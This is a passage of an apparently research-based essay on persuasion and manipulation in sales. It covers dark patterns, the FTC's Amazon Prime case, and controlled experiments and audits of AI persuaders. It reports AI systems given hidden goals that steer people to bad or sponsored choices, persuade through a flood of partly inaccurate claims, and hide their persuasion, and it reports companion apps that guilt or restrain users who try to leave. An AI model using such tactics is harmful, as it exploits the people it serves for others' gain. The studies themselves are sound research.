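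If she pays the $115 to save effort, that may be quite rational once she has reached the checkout. Like John, whose friend revealed only after dinner that he had no wallet, she understands the situation when she pays, so her reasoning isn't bypassed, but somebody else made paying the easiest way out. Still, random assignment makes it very unlikely that the visitors who saw the fees late cared more about good seats, so their extra spending came from the order in which StubHub gave them the information.

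Experience with the site helped only a little. Visitors who had been there at least ten times still spent 15% more when the fees came late. Those who bought with late fees were slightly more likely to return within the year, which doesn't fit the idea that they felt cheated. Blake and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since people also learn from a first purchase that the site delivers its tickets.

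An earlier StubHub experiment gave similar results. In 2012 the site included its fees from the start for 33 of 99 soccer matches, and visitors were about 13% less likely to buy tickets for those, though the result was only marginally significant. But a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which Blake and colleagues also discuss, found no overall effect. The cinema hid a surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people began to buy, but enough dropped out at the end to cancel the gain. StubHub's customers had more comparisons to redo, because a stadium offers hundreds of seats at different prices, while a cinema-goer has usually settled on one film.

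### Mild and aggressive designs

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how far dark patterns change what people agree to. They asked American adults about privacy, then told them that the survey company had enrolled them in an identity theft protection service. Unless they declined, they would get it free at first and then pay either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the researchers never charged them and explained everything at the end.

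| Design | What people had to do to refuse | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Click "decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Pass over a button marked as recommended, state that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | Do all of that, sit through timed pages about identity theft, and answer a confusingly worded question | 41.9% |

The researchers assigned people to the designs at random, so about 11 in every 100 people in each group would have accepted a plain offer. Of the 42 in 100 who accepted under the aggressive design, roughly 31 therefore did so because of the design. They did not want what they bought, since similar people turned the offer down when refusing was easy.

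Once the dark patterns were in place, price barely affected whether people accepted the offer, as we would expect if they were no longer responding to its merits. This result is the closest these studies come to directly testing whether a worse deal would have led more people to refuse.

A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tiresome to refuse worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well, while messages urging people to act at once made no difference. Someone who misreads a trick question and clicks the wrong button has made no judgement about the service, so the design has bypassed her reason almost completely. If she instead gives in after the fourth page, she knows what she is doing, but she accepts so that she will be left alone.

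The failure of the urgent messages is surprising, given that Mathur and colleagues found 481 timers and other warnings that a deal was about to end. Sellers may be copying each other without knowing what works. Or urgency may work for concert tickets but not for an identity-theft service, because buyers don't expect the service to sell out. Either way, there is less evidence that the countdown in version C of the plot sale works than its popularity with sellers suggests.

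The aggressive design put people in a worse mood and led more of them to abandon the survey. The mild design more than doubled acceptance without this backlash, and it worked better on people with less education. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has good reason to prefer the mild design, even though it wins fewer customers at the time. Customers won by the mild design are also less likely to realise they have something to complain about.

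In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues describe a common reply to such findings, that people who care enough will protect themselves, so governments need not intervene. This reply has some merit, since 58% of the participants refused even the aggressive design. But people then have to prove they mean no by sitting through several pages, when saying yes takes one click.

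### First offers

In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler had people play buyers and sellers in simulated price negotiations. In all three experiments, whichever side made the first offer got the better price, and the size of that offer strongly predicted the final price. The usual explanation is anchoring, a cognitive bias in which the first number people hear pulls their later estimates towards it.

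The advantage vanished when the other negotiator focused on a price that favoured her, such as the price she hoped for or the worst price her opponent would accept. An owner who kept her own target in mind would therefore have a decent defence against an absurdly low opening offer, even if she were no cleverer than the buyer.

In 2006, Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie combined the results of negotiation studies and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final price. That is a large effect for this kind of research, but opening figures still accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in final prices. The correlation was weaker when negotiators had experience or plenty of information.

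Being influenced by a first offer isn't always a mistake, because the offer may contain information. If a buyer opens at 60,000, the owner learns something about what the buyer is likely to pay. To isolate the bias, researchers use numbers that carry no information. The large Many Labs replication project reported in 2014 that such numbers strongly affected people's guesses about facts such as the height of Mount Everest. But Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods. People may be easier to sway about facts they don't know than about what something is worth to them. If so, an extreme offer is most dangerous to an owner who has no idea what land sells for.

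These negotiations are mostly evidence of how two sides divided the gap between their limits, so we can learn little from them about version C, where the owner sells for less than her own limit.

### Agreement first, cost later

Car dealers have long used a trick in which the salesman offers a very good price, waits until the customer has decided to buy, and then claims to have found a reason why the price must go up. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the principle in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance* (1978). They telephoned students and asked them to take part in a 7 a.m. experiment. When the callers mentioned the time at the start, 24% of the students turned up, compared with 53% when the callers mentioned it only after the student had agreed to take part.

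The students knew the time before they gave their final answer, just as StubHub's customers knew the full price. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty found in 1981 that the technique worked when the same person made both requests, but not when a different person made the second one. This suggests that the order mattered because people felt they owed something to the person they had said yes to. That feeling is a poor reason to get up at six, but acting on it isn't necessarily a mistake, since many people value keeping their word. The caller took advantage of this by getting them to agree before telling them the time.

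House sales offer the same opportunity. In England, where an accepted offer doesn't bind either side until they exchange contracts, a buyer sometimes lowers his offer at the last moment. By then the seller may have packed her furniture and committed to another house. She can still refuse, but she may be right to accept, because starting again could cost her more than the reduction. If we looked only at her final decision, we would see a well-informed adult making a sensible choice.

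### What Amazon's records showed

An experiment can show that a design misleads people without showing whether a company intended it to. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s case against Amazon provides rare evidence of what a seller's employees knew. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, sued in June 2023 over Prime, Amazon's subscription for delivery and other services.

The FTC alleged that Amazon had led about 35 million people to subscribe without realising it. Willkie (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, says that the company's internal documents often referred to "accidental" sign-ups. According to the FTC's account in Fortune (2025), employees described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer" and driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

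Amazon answered that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and that most customers found them clear. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), it also maintained that customers had actively enrolled by clicking a sign-up button. This defence treats the click as agreement, but in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, many of those who clicked an answer to the trick question had not decided to buy anything.

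In September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law on online subscriptions by taking customers' billing details before telling them the terms, according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025). JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* reports that he left most of the other allegations, including those about consent and cancellation, for the trial. The two sides settled just after the trial opened, and Amazon agreed to pay $1 billion in penalties and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon admitted no guilt, as Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes, and because the case settled, no court decided whether the company had set out to trick anyone.

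The quoted phrases show that some employees knew customers were signing up by accident and felt uneasy about it, but not that anyone designed the pages to make this happen. More damagingly, the FTC alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected changes that would have made it easier to cancel, because these would have cost the company money. If that is true, the company was careless in Klenk's sense about whether its design helped customers to see their reasons, even if nobody wanted to confuse them.

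The number of people who subscribed by accident is uncertain. Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* reports that, under the settlement, customers who signed up through certain offers and then used few of Prime's benefits would automatically receive $51. Low use is a reasonable sign that someone never wanted a subscription, but far from proof. The gym members DellaVigna and Malmendier studied knowingly bought memberships they hardly used, and a person who joined Prime by accident may then have ordered something every week.

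### From human sellers to a more capable one

Most of these sellers showed the same few pages to everybody, yet a fixed web page more than tripled the share of people who accepted a service that few of them wanted. StubHub learned in less than two weeks which of two designs earned more by trying both. An AI buyer that bargained with thousands of owners could run such trials constantly, record what worked on which kind of person, and keep to methods mild enough to avoid a backlash.

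The AI might also know an owner's habits better than she does, as a gym can with its members. Suppose it offers her 95,000 for the plot, with the right to buy it back at the same price within two years. She accepts less than her usual 100,000 because she is sure she would use this right if she regretted the sale. The AI has seen many owners let the same right lapse, and expects her to do so too. The offer is truthful, and the AI did nothing to make her overestimate how likely she is to use the right.

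But none of these studies compared a weak persuader with a strong one, so they don't show that these effects grow with the seller's ability. The methods that worked best, such as trick questions and tiresome cancellation, depend on control of the page rather than persuasiveness, so a mediocre designer can use them about as well as a brilliant one. They would also be much less useful against an owner who has a lawyer read the contract before signing.

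The sums were also small, and people would presumably take more care over their land than over a service costing a few dollars a month. But Blake and colleagues suspect that fees revealed late matter most in markets where people rarely buy, such as property. Their evidence is that StubHub's most frequent visitors reacted less to late fees, but those visitors may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to experience.

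The inference is weakest for sales like the one in version C. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants had probably never considered what protection against identity theft was worth to them, whereas the owner had thought calmly about her plot and settled on a figure. Researchers would have to ask people for their figure before the bargaining began, and again a month after it ended, to find out how often a skilled seller or buyer can push them past it.

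## Controlled experiments with AI persuaders

Unlike the studies of human sellers, experiments with AI can compare weak persuaders with strong ones, because researchers can give a novice, an expert and a machine the same task and randomly assign listeners to them. In many experiments, researchers also record people's views before and after the conversation. Most of these experiments involve opinions, small donations and cheap purchases, so they are more informative about persuasion in general than about selling land.

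### AI against human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, in which 6,923 listeners took part in 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first experiment, listeners rated how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the position by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to that group.

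The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they persuaded more. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. A third experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

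| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved listeners | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching seems to have helped the debaters a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. Even the most persuasive, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, four points less than the AI's.

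The AI also persuaded 48% of the listeners who initially opposed a position, while the human groups persuaded between 24% and 34%.

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved money. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage if they were used to speaking to people rather than typing, but the result is good evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions.

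### When the AI writes no faster than a person

In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

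Per word, the AI argued about as well as the best debaters, and it beat them by writing far more in the same conversation. Its advantage therefore looks easier to explain and to limit. A rule could require an AI buyer to write short messages and wait between them. The buyer would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and most landowners are not used to dealing with anyone that persuasive.

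The experiment's rules may also have exaggerated the difference between humans and the AI. To keep AI-written text out of the conversations, the researchers stopped the human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. A human sales team with a library of prepared answers could send much more text.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words help because they contain more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could not detect a remaining difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

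Slowing the AI down changed listeners' impressions in a way that fits this explanation. Their ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points.

This still doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims alone, and the slowed AI differed in speed and length as well as content. The 89% figure also describes group averages, so it doesn't mean we could predict one person's change of mind by counting the claims she heard.

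### Informing people or overloading them

On the favourable reading, the AI persuades rationally and simply has more facts. It tells people things they didn't know, and they change their minds because of what they learn. The AI's lead was larger among listeners who knew less about the issue beforehand, as we would expect if it were filling gaps in their knowledge. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. If this reading is right, an owner who sells after such a conversation is in a similar position to the owner in version A, who sells because of a true flood survey.

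The unfavourable reading is that listeners give way because they cannot keep up. An AI that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation makes about one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for a listener to check while also reading and typing. She may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, or run out of replies. People who know little about an issue would also be the least able to object, so the AI's larger lead among them fits this reading equally well.

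The findings about accuracy favour the second reading. If listeners were weighing each claim properly, false claims should have persuaded them less. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation between groups, less than the total number of claims did. Inaccurate claims were also just as strongly associated with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, so this feeling is poor evidence that the AI informed them. They barely noticed the inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up. An owner who felt convinced after such a conversation would therefore have little reason to think that true claims had convinced her.

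This doesn't show that the AI mostly misled people, since an inaccurate claim might be a slightly wrong statistic that supports a reasonable point. Accuracy also varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A company could build an AI that made 37 true claims per conversation, and listeners might be better informed than if they had talked to a person. But this would depend on the company, since listeners seem unable to tell such an AI from an inaccurate one.

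The evidence therefore suggests that people respond to factual content, as they do in rational persuasion, but without doing much of the weighing that rational persuasion requires. A further experiment could test whether overload explains this by randomly varying how many of the AI's claims are false and how long listeners have to check them. If extra time made the false claims less persuasive but not the true ones, the problem would be overload, and slowing the conversation down would help. If extra time made no difference, people would need outside help with checking.

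### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in a follow-up they had not preregistered. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

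These results are weak evidence that the AI had not overloaded people. Opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster than those they have thought through, so overloaded listeners should have gone back to their old views sooner than people who had talked to a slower human. But 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. The evidence is weak because both remaining effects were so small.

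Fading matters less for a sale than for an opinion. If a voter's view has drifted back by election day, she votes as she would have anyway, but an owner who drifts back to her old price after signing a contract is still bound by it. The buyer only needs to keep her convinced until she signs. This is a good argument for giving her time to reconsider, though we can't tell from the follow-up how much she would need. It took place months later, so most of the effect could have disappeared within days or lasted until well into the spring. Nobody has tested whether another conversation during the wait would renew the effect.

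### Manipulative tactics and persuasive success

Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade by providing information, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that was told to manipulate. The researchers, mainly from Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance or health.

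They distinguish a system's manipulative propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its persuasive effect, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. A system could try to manipulate people constantly and fail, or change many minds by giving good reasons.

The 3,309 participants in the finance experiments divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between two invented funds, one steady and one risky. For British and American participants, the steady fund might gain around 8% in a good year and lose around 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. About a third of the participants then read cards with analysts' opinions that favoured one fund. The others talked to an AI that had secret instructions to argue for one fund. For half of them, the AI also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as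 appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. For the other half, it had only the secret goal and instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone.

Participants then divided the money again. They also received a small real bonus, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. They believed a staked bonus might double, stay the same or fall by half, depending on how the strategy would have performed in the past. The percentages in the table follow from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues give.

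| What participants did | Cards | AI with a covert goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much more money into the fund they already preferred, when the persuader favoured it | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund, when the persuader favoured that one | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked some of their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

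Both AIs did much better than the cards at changing how people divided the money, and somewhat better at getting them to stake their bonus. The instruction to manipulate made a statistically significant difference only in the first row.

These figures show that the AI influenced people's choices, but not that it led them into mistakes. Neither fund was the wrong choice, since a person can sensibly prefer risk or safety. Staking the bonus shows that someone has confidence in her strategy, and the bet may have been a good one.

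Some of the difference between the AI and the cards may come from having a conversation at all, since the experiment had no group that discussed the funds with a neutral AI. The AI's large advantage in finance is also partly due to the cards doing unusually badly there. In the health experiments, where people chose between two invented supplements, the cards strengthened the existing preferences of 58% of participants. The AI instructed to manipulate did about the same, at 59%, and the AI with only a covert goal did worse, at 50%. However, the AI also got more people to switch sides in finance than in health.

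### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. It detected at least one in 30.3% of the messages from the AI instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of those from the AI given only a covert goal. But the two AIs did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition.

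One reason may be that the tactics offset each other. Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour, while those in which it blamed a group of outsiders or made people doubt their sources of information were more likely to change their beliefs. An instruction that increases the use of all these tactics could therefore have very little overall effect. These are only correlations, though. An AI might appeal to fear because a listener was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

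Another likely reason is that both AIs argued for one side throughout the conversation. The eight tactics include false promises and false urgency, but they don't include leaving out true facts. If one-sided argument caused most of the effect, it did so in both conditions, and the researchers' count of manipulative tactics would miss it. For example, a buyer that never mentions the planned road in version B could score very well on this test.

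The count was also unreliable for difficult cases. The language model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with ordinary human judges only 57% of the time on a set that included many borderline ones. Such errors could hide a real connection between manipulation and success. Other results in the study suggest that there is one, since the instruction to manipulate helped on one measure in finance and on both measures of belief in health.

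Someone testing an AI buyer therefore can't infer from a low count of manipulative phrases that the buyer has little influence over owners, or from a high success rate that it manipulates them. On many philosophical accounts, the buyer could also wrong an owner by trying to manipulate her and failing. Akbulut and colleagues likewise count the attempt as a harm in itself.

### Leading people to worse choices

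An experiment can show that an AI has led people into mistakes only if some options are clearly worse than others. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to imagine being a user with a stated problem, and gave them one good option and three bad ones. In the financial scenarios, the user wanted something like a fitness tracker within a budget. The bad options were a product that looked like a scam, one that cost too much, and one with a low initial price but a subscription that would eventually push the total over budget. In the emotional scenarios, such as a quarrel with a close friend, the user could deal with the problem constructively, avoid it, vent about it or blame herself.

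Participants rated the options, talked to an AI based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant. A second group had an assistant with a hidden goal of steering them to a particular bad option, for which it earned imaginary points. A third group had an assistant with the same goal and a list of manipulative strategies from the psychological literature.

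In the financial scenarios, people moved to a bad option in about 61% of cases when the assistant had a hidden goal and 60% when it was also given strategies. The figure for the neutral assistant is 28% in the study's results but 36% in its abstract, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% with the hidden goal, 42% with the added strategies and 13% for the neutral assistant. People also moved to the good option much less often when the assistant had a hidden goal. In the financial scenarios, 5% did so, compared with 32% for the neutral assistant.

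Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough for an AI to manipulate people, without expert tactics. This fits Google DeepMind's finance experiments, where instructing the AI to manipulate made only a small difference. But Sabour and colleagues also instructed the assistant with a hidden goal to reason about each participant's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, using the results of a personality test. The experiment therefore shows that a list of strategies added little to an AI that was already looking for people's weaknesses, but not what an AI would do with only a hidden goal.

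Most participants found the assistants helpful, including 87% of those whose financial assistant had a hidden goal. In that group, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the strategies. The strategies may have made the influence easier to notice without making it more effective.

The main weakness of this study is that the participants had nothing at stake. Someone pretending to need a fitness tracker has little reason to worry about a subscription fee. Participants may also have assumed that the assistant was there to help them complete the task, whereas a landowner talking to a buyer knows that the buyer wants her land.

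### A shopping assistant that favours some products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a choice closer to a real purchase. The researchers told 2,012 regular e-book readers that they would receive whichever book they chose from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading AI models, which either showed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally, or tried to persuade people to choose them.

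| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Conversation alone made little difference, since the neutral AI did about as well as the search page, but instructing the AI to persuade changed the choice of roughly 34 people in every 100. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and the AI was not leading people to books that suited them better.

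It did this more by playing down the other books than by praising the sponsored ones. The AI praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so praise could not explain why only some conversations succeeded. The best predictors of success were adding doubts and caveats to the descriptions of other books, and keeping those descriptions short and flat. The AI rarely made things up. The buyer in version B behaves in much the same way.

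An AI that hid its persuasion had to describe the other books more fairly, which reduced its success by a third. But it still got far more people to choose sponsored books than the search page did, and hardly anyone could say which books it had promoted.

The warning and labels did not reduce the AI's success by a statistically significant amount. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered study that recruited 2,800 people, found a similar result. Participants discussed a personal dispute with an AI instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Warning them about this changed what they thought of the AI but not its influence on them. Both results support the objection that manipulation need not be hidden.

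Finally, Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, and the researchers take this as a sign that the AI had produced genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that would cost about $7, so they may not have cared much which book they got. Someone steered from one decent novel to another loses very little and has no strong reason to change her mind. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in the groups with a persuasive AI and hardly at all in the search group, so a minority did mind how they had come to choose.

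### Advisers without a goal, and a sales agent in the field

Another experiment suggests that writing long, fluent messages is not enough for an AI to change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with an AI, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts about the charity. People found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

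Nobody had told this AI to persuade anyone. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. It had adapted to the people it was talking to, so the result is compatible with the idea that claims persuade as long as they all support the same conclusion.

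Maier and colleagues also found that people rated an adviser as less manipulative when it agreed with them. So an owner may feel that a buyer is honest partly because it has often told her she is right.

The newest evidence about sales comes from a company's test of its own product. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of his company's sales agent, an AI trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to this agent, another AI or no agent, and some sites also had human staff. Tannenbaum reports that the agent raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those who talked to the AI bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to human staff. If independent researchers confirm this, experienced shop staff can sell about as well as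 an AI that would probably beat them at arguing about policy. But shop staff mostly help people who already want something, which leaves less room for persuasion.

### What the experiments leave untested

The designs differ in what people decided, what they had at stake, and whether the experiment could show that they had chosen badly.

| Experiment | What people could gain or lose | Compared with | Could it show a bad choice? |
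|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Nothing | Human persuaders and an unrelated chat | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | £1 | Canvassers and an unrelated chat | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | A small bonus | One-sided cards | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing | A neutral AI | Yes |
| Salvi and colleagues | A book | A search page and a neutral AI | Partly |
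| Maier and colleagues | A chance of £97 | A human adviser and no advice | No |

None of these people was deciding about a home, savings or land. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious losses to find out how easily an AI could cause them, so evidence about high stakes will have to come mainly from decisions people were going to make anyway. We can't assume the effects would be smaller when the stakes are higher. People think harder about large decisions, but they may also spend longer talking to the persuader.

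None of the experiments involved bargaining over a price either, and skill at persuasion may not carry over to it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate with each other over deals with several parts. Agents that knew what the other side wanted took this into account early on, but they did not reliably get better terms, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. These agents are therefore still some way from matching the buyer who sees through an owner's bluffs and takes nearly all the gains. However, they were negotiating with other machines, and people might be easier to exploit.

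Nearly all the conversations were single sessions between strangers. The buyer in version D has months to learn what an owner cares about and gain her trust. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that human persuaders whom people already know, such as friends and doctors, may do better than strangers. The same could be true of an assistant that has managed someone's affairs for years.

The experiments also don't show how often the same persuader succeeds with good deals and with bad ones. Sabour and colleagues came closest, but their manipulative assistants argued only for bad options. A researcher could have one AI try to sell both good and bad products, chosen at random, and compare its success with each.

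No persuader in these experiments was close to irresistible. Even at its most persuasive, the shopping assistant failed to persuade 39% of the people who used it. The results also don't show how quickly persuaders are improving. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models, but these all belonged to the same generation. To measure improvement, researchers would have to test successive generations of models on the same task with similar groups of people.

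## Audits and field reports of deployed AI systems

Most of the AI systems in the experiments were instructed to persuade people. A system in everyday use might manipulate people without such instructions, because its training rewarded whatever pleased users or kept them talking. Auditors test for this by sending messages to AI systems and classifying the replies.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

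AI companion apps offer a character to talk to as a friend, a partner or a source of comfort. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They first searched the logs of three chatbots for 60 common farewells, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl", which show that a user is leaving while the app can still reply. Between 12% and 23% of conversations contained one, and more than half of the longest conversations did.

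The researchers then said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps. The users were simulated: GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of them sorted the companions' replies into six manipulative tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something she will miss
- implying that her leaving would hurt the companion
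- pressing her to answer a question
- carrying on as if she had not said goodbye
- restraining her in words, for instance by describing how the companion grabs her arm

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 27% and Chai in 14%. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, used none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that did, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

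The two coders' near-perfect agreement shows only that they applied their categories consistently. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, but a friend who says "You're leaving already?" may just be polite. On three of the apps, the researchers also talked to randomly chosen popular characters, many of which users had created. Someone who picks a possessive character may want it to be possessive. But the simulated users had shown no sign of wanting this, and four exchanges are too few to establish a relationship.

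### Staying without enjoying it

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to quit the app and to criticise it to others.

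| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Would quit | Would criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| It needs the user and begs her to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

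The hint of one more thing made people curious enough to stay, while the other tactics made some of them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not keep them there. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, people repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, they replied politely, as they would to a person, and some promised to come back later.

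The hint kept people longest and caused no more resentment than a neutral goodbye, although readers rated it as more manipulative. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore have no reason to remove it. The mild dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested had the same commercial advantage. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a bond with the AI. However, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), the summary of a later talk on this research, adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they suspected manipulation.

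An extra minute and a half of chat is a small loss, and the experiments followed people for only one session. They are still relevant to bargaining because an owner's main protection against a bad offer is walking away, and a buyer that can keep her talking after she has decided to leave has more time to change her mind.

### How training can produce tactics that nobody chose

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps' instructions or whether the tactics emerged from training. Developers need not have intended them. If a company tested several replies to a farewell and automatically kept the one after which people stayed longest, then given the results in the table, it would keep the hint, even if nobody at the company had read it.

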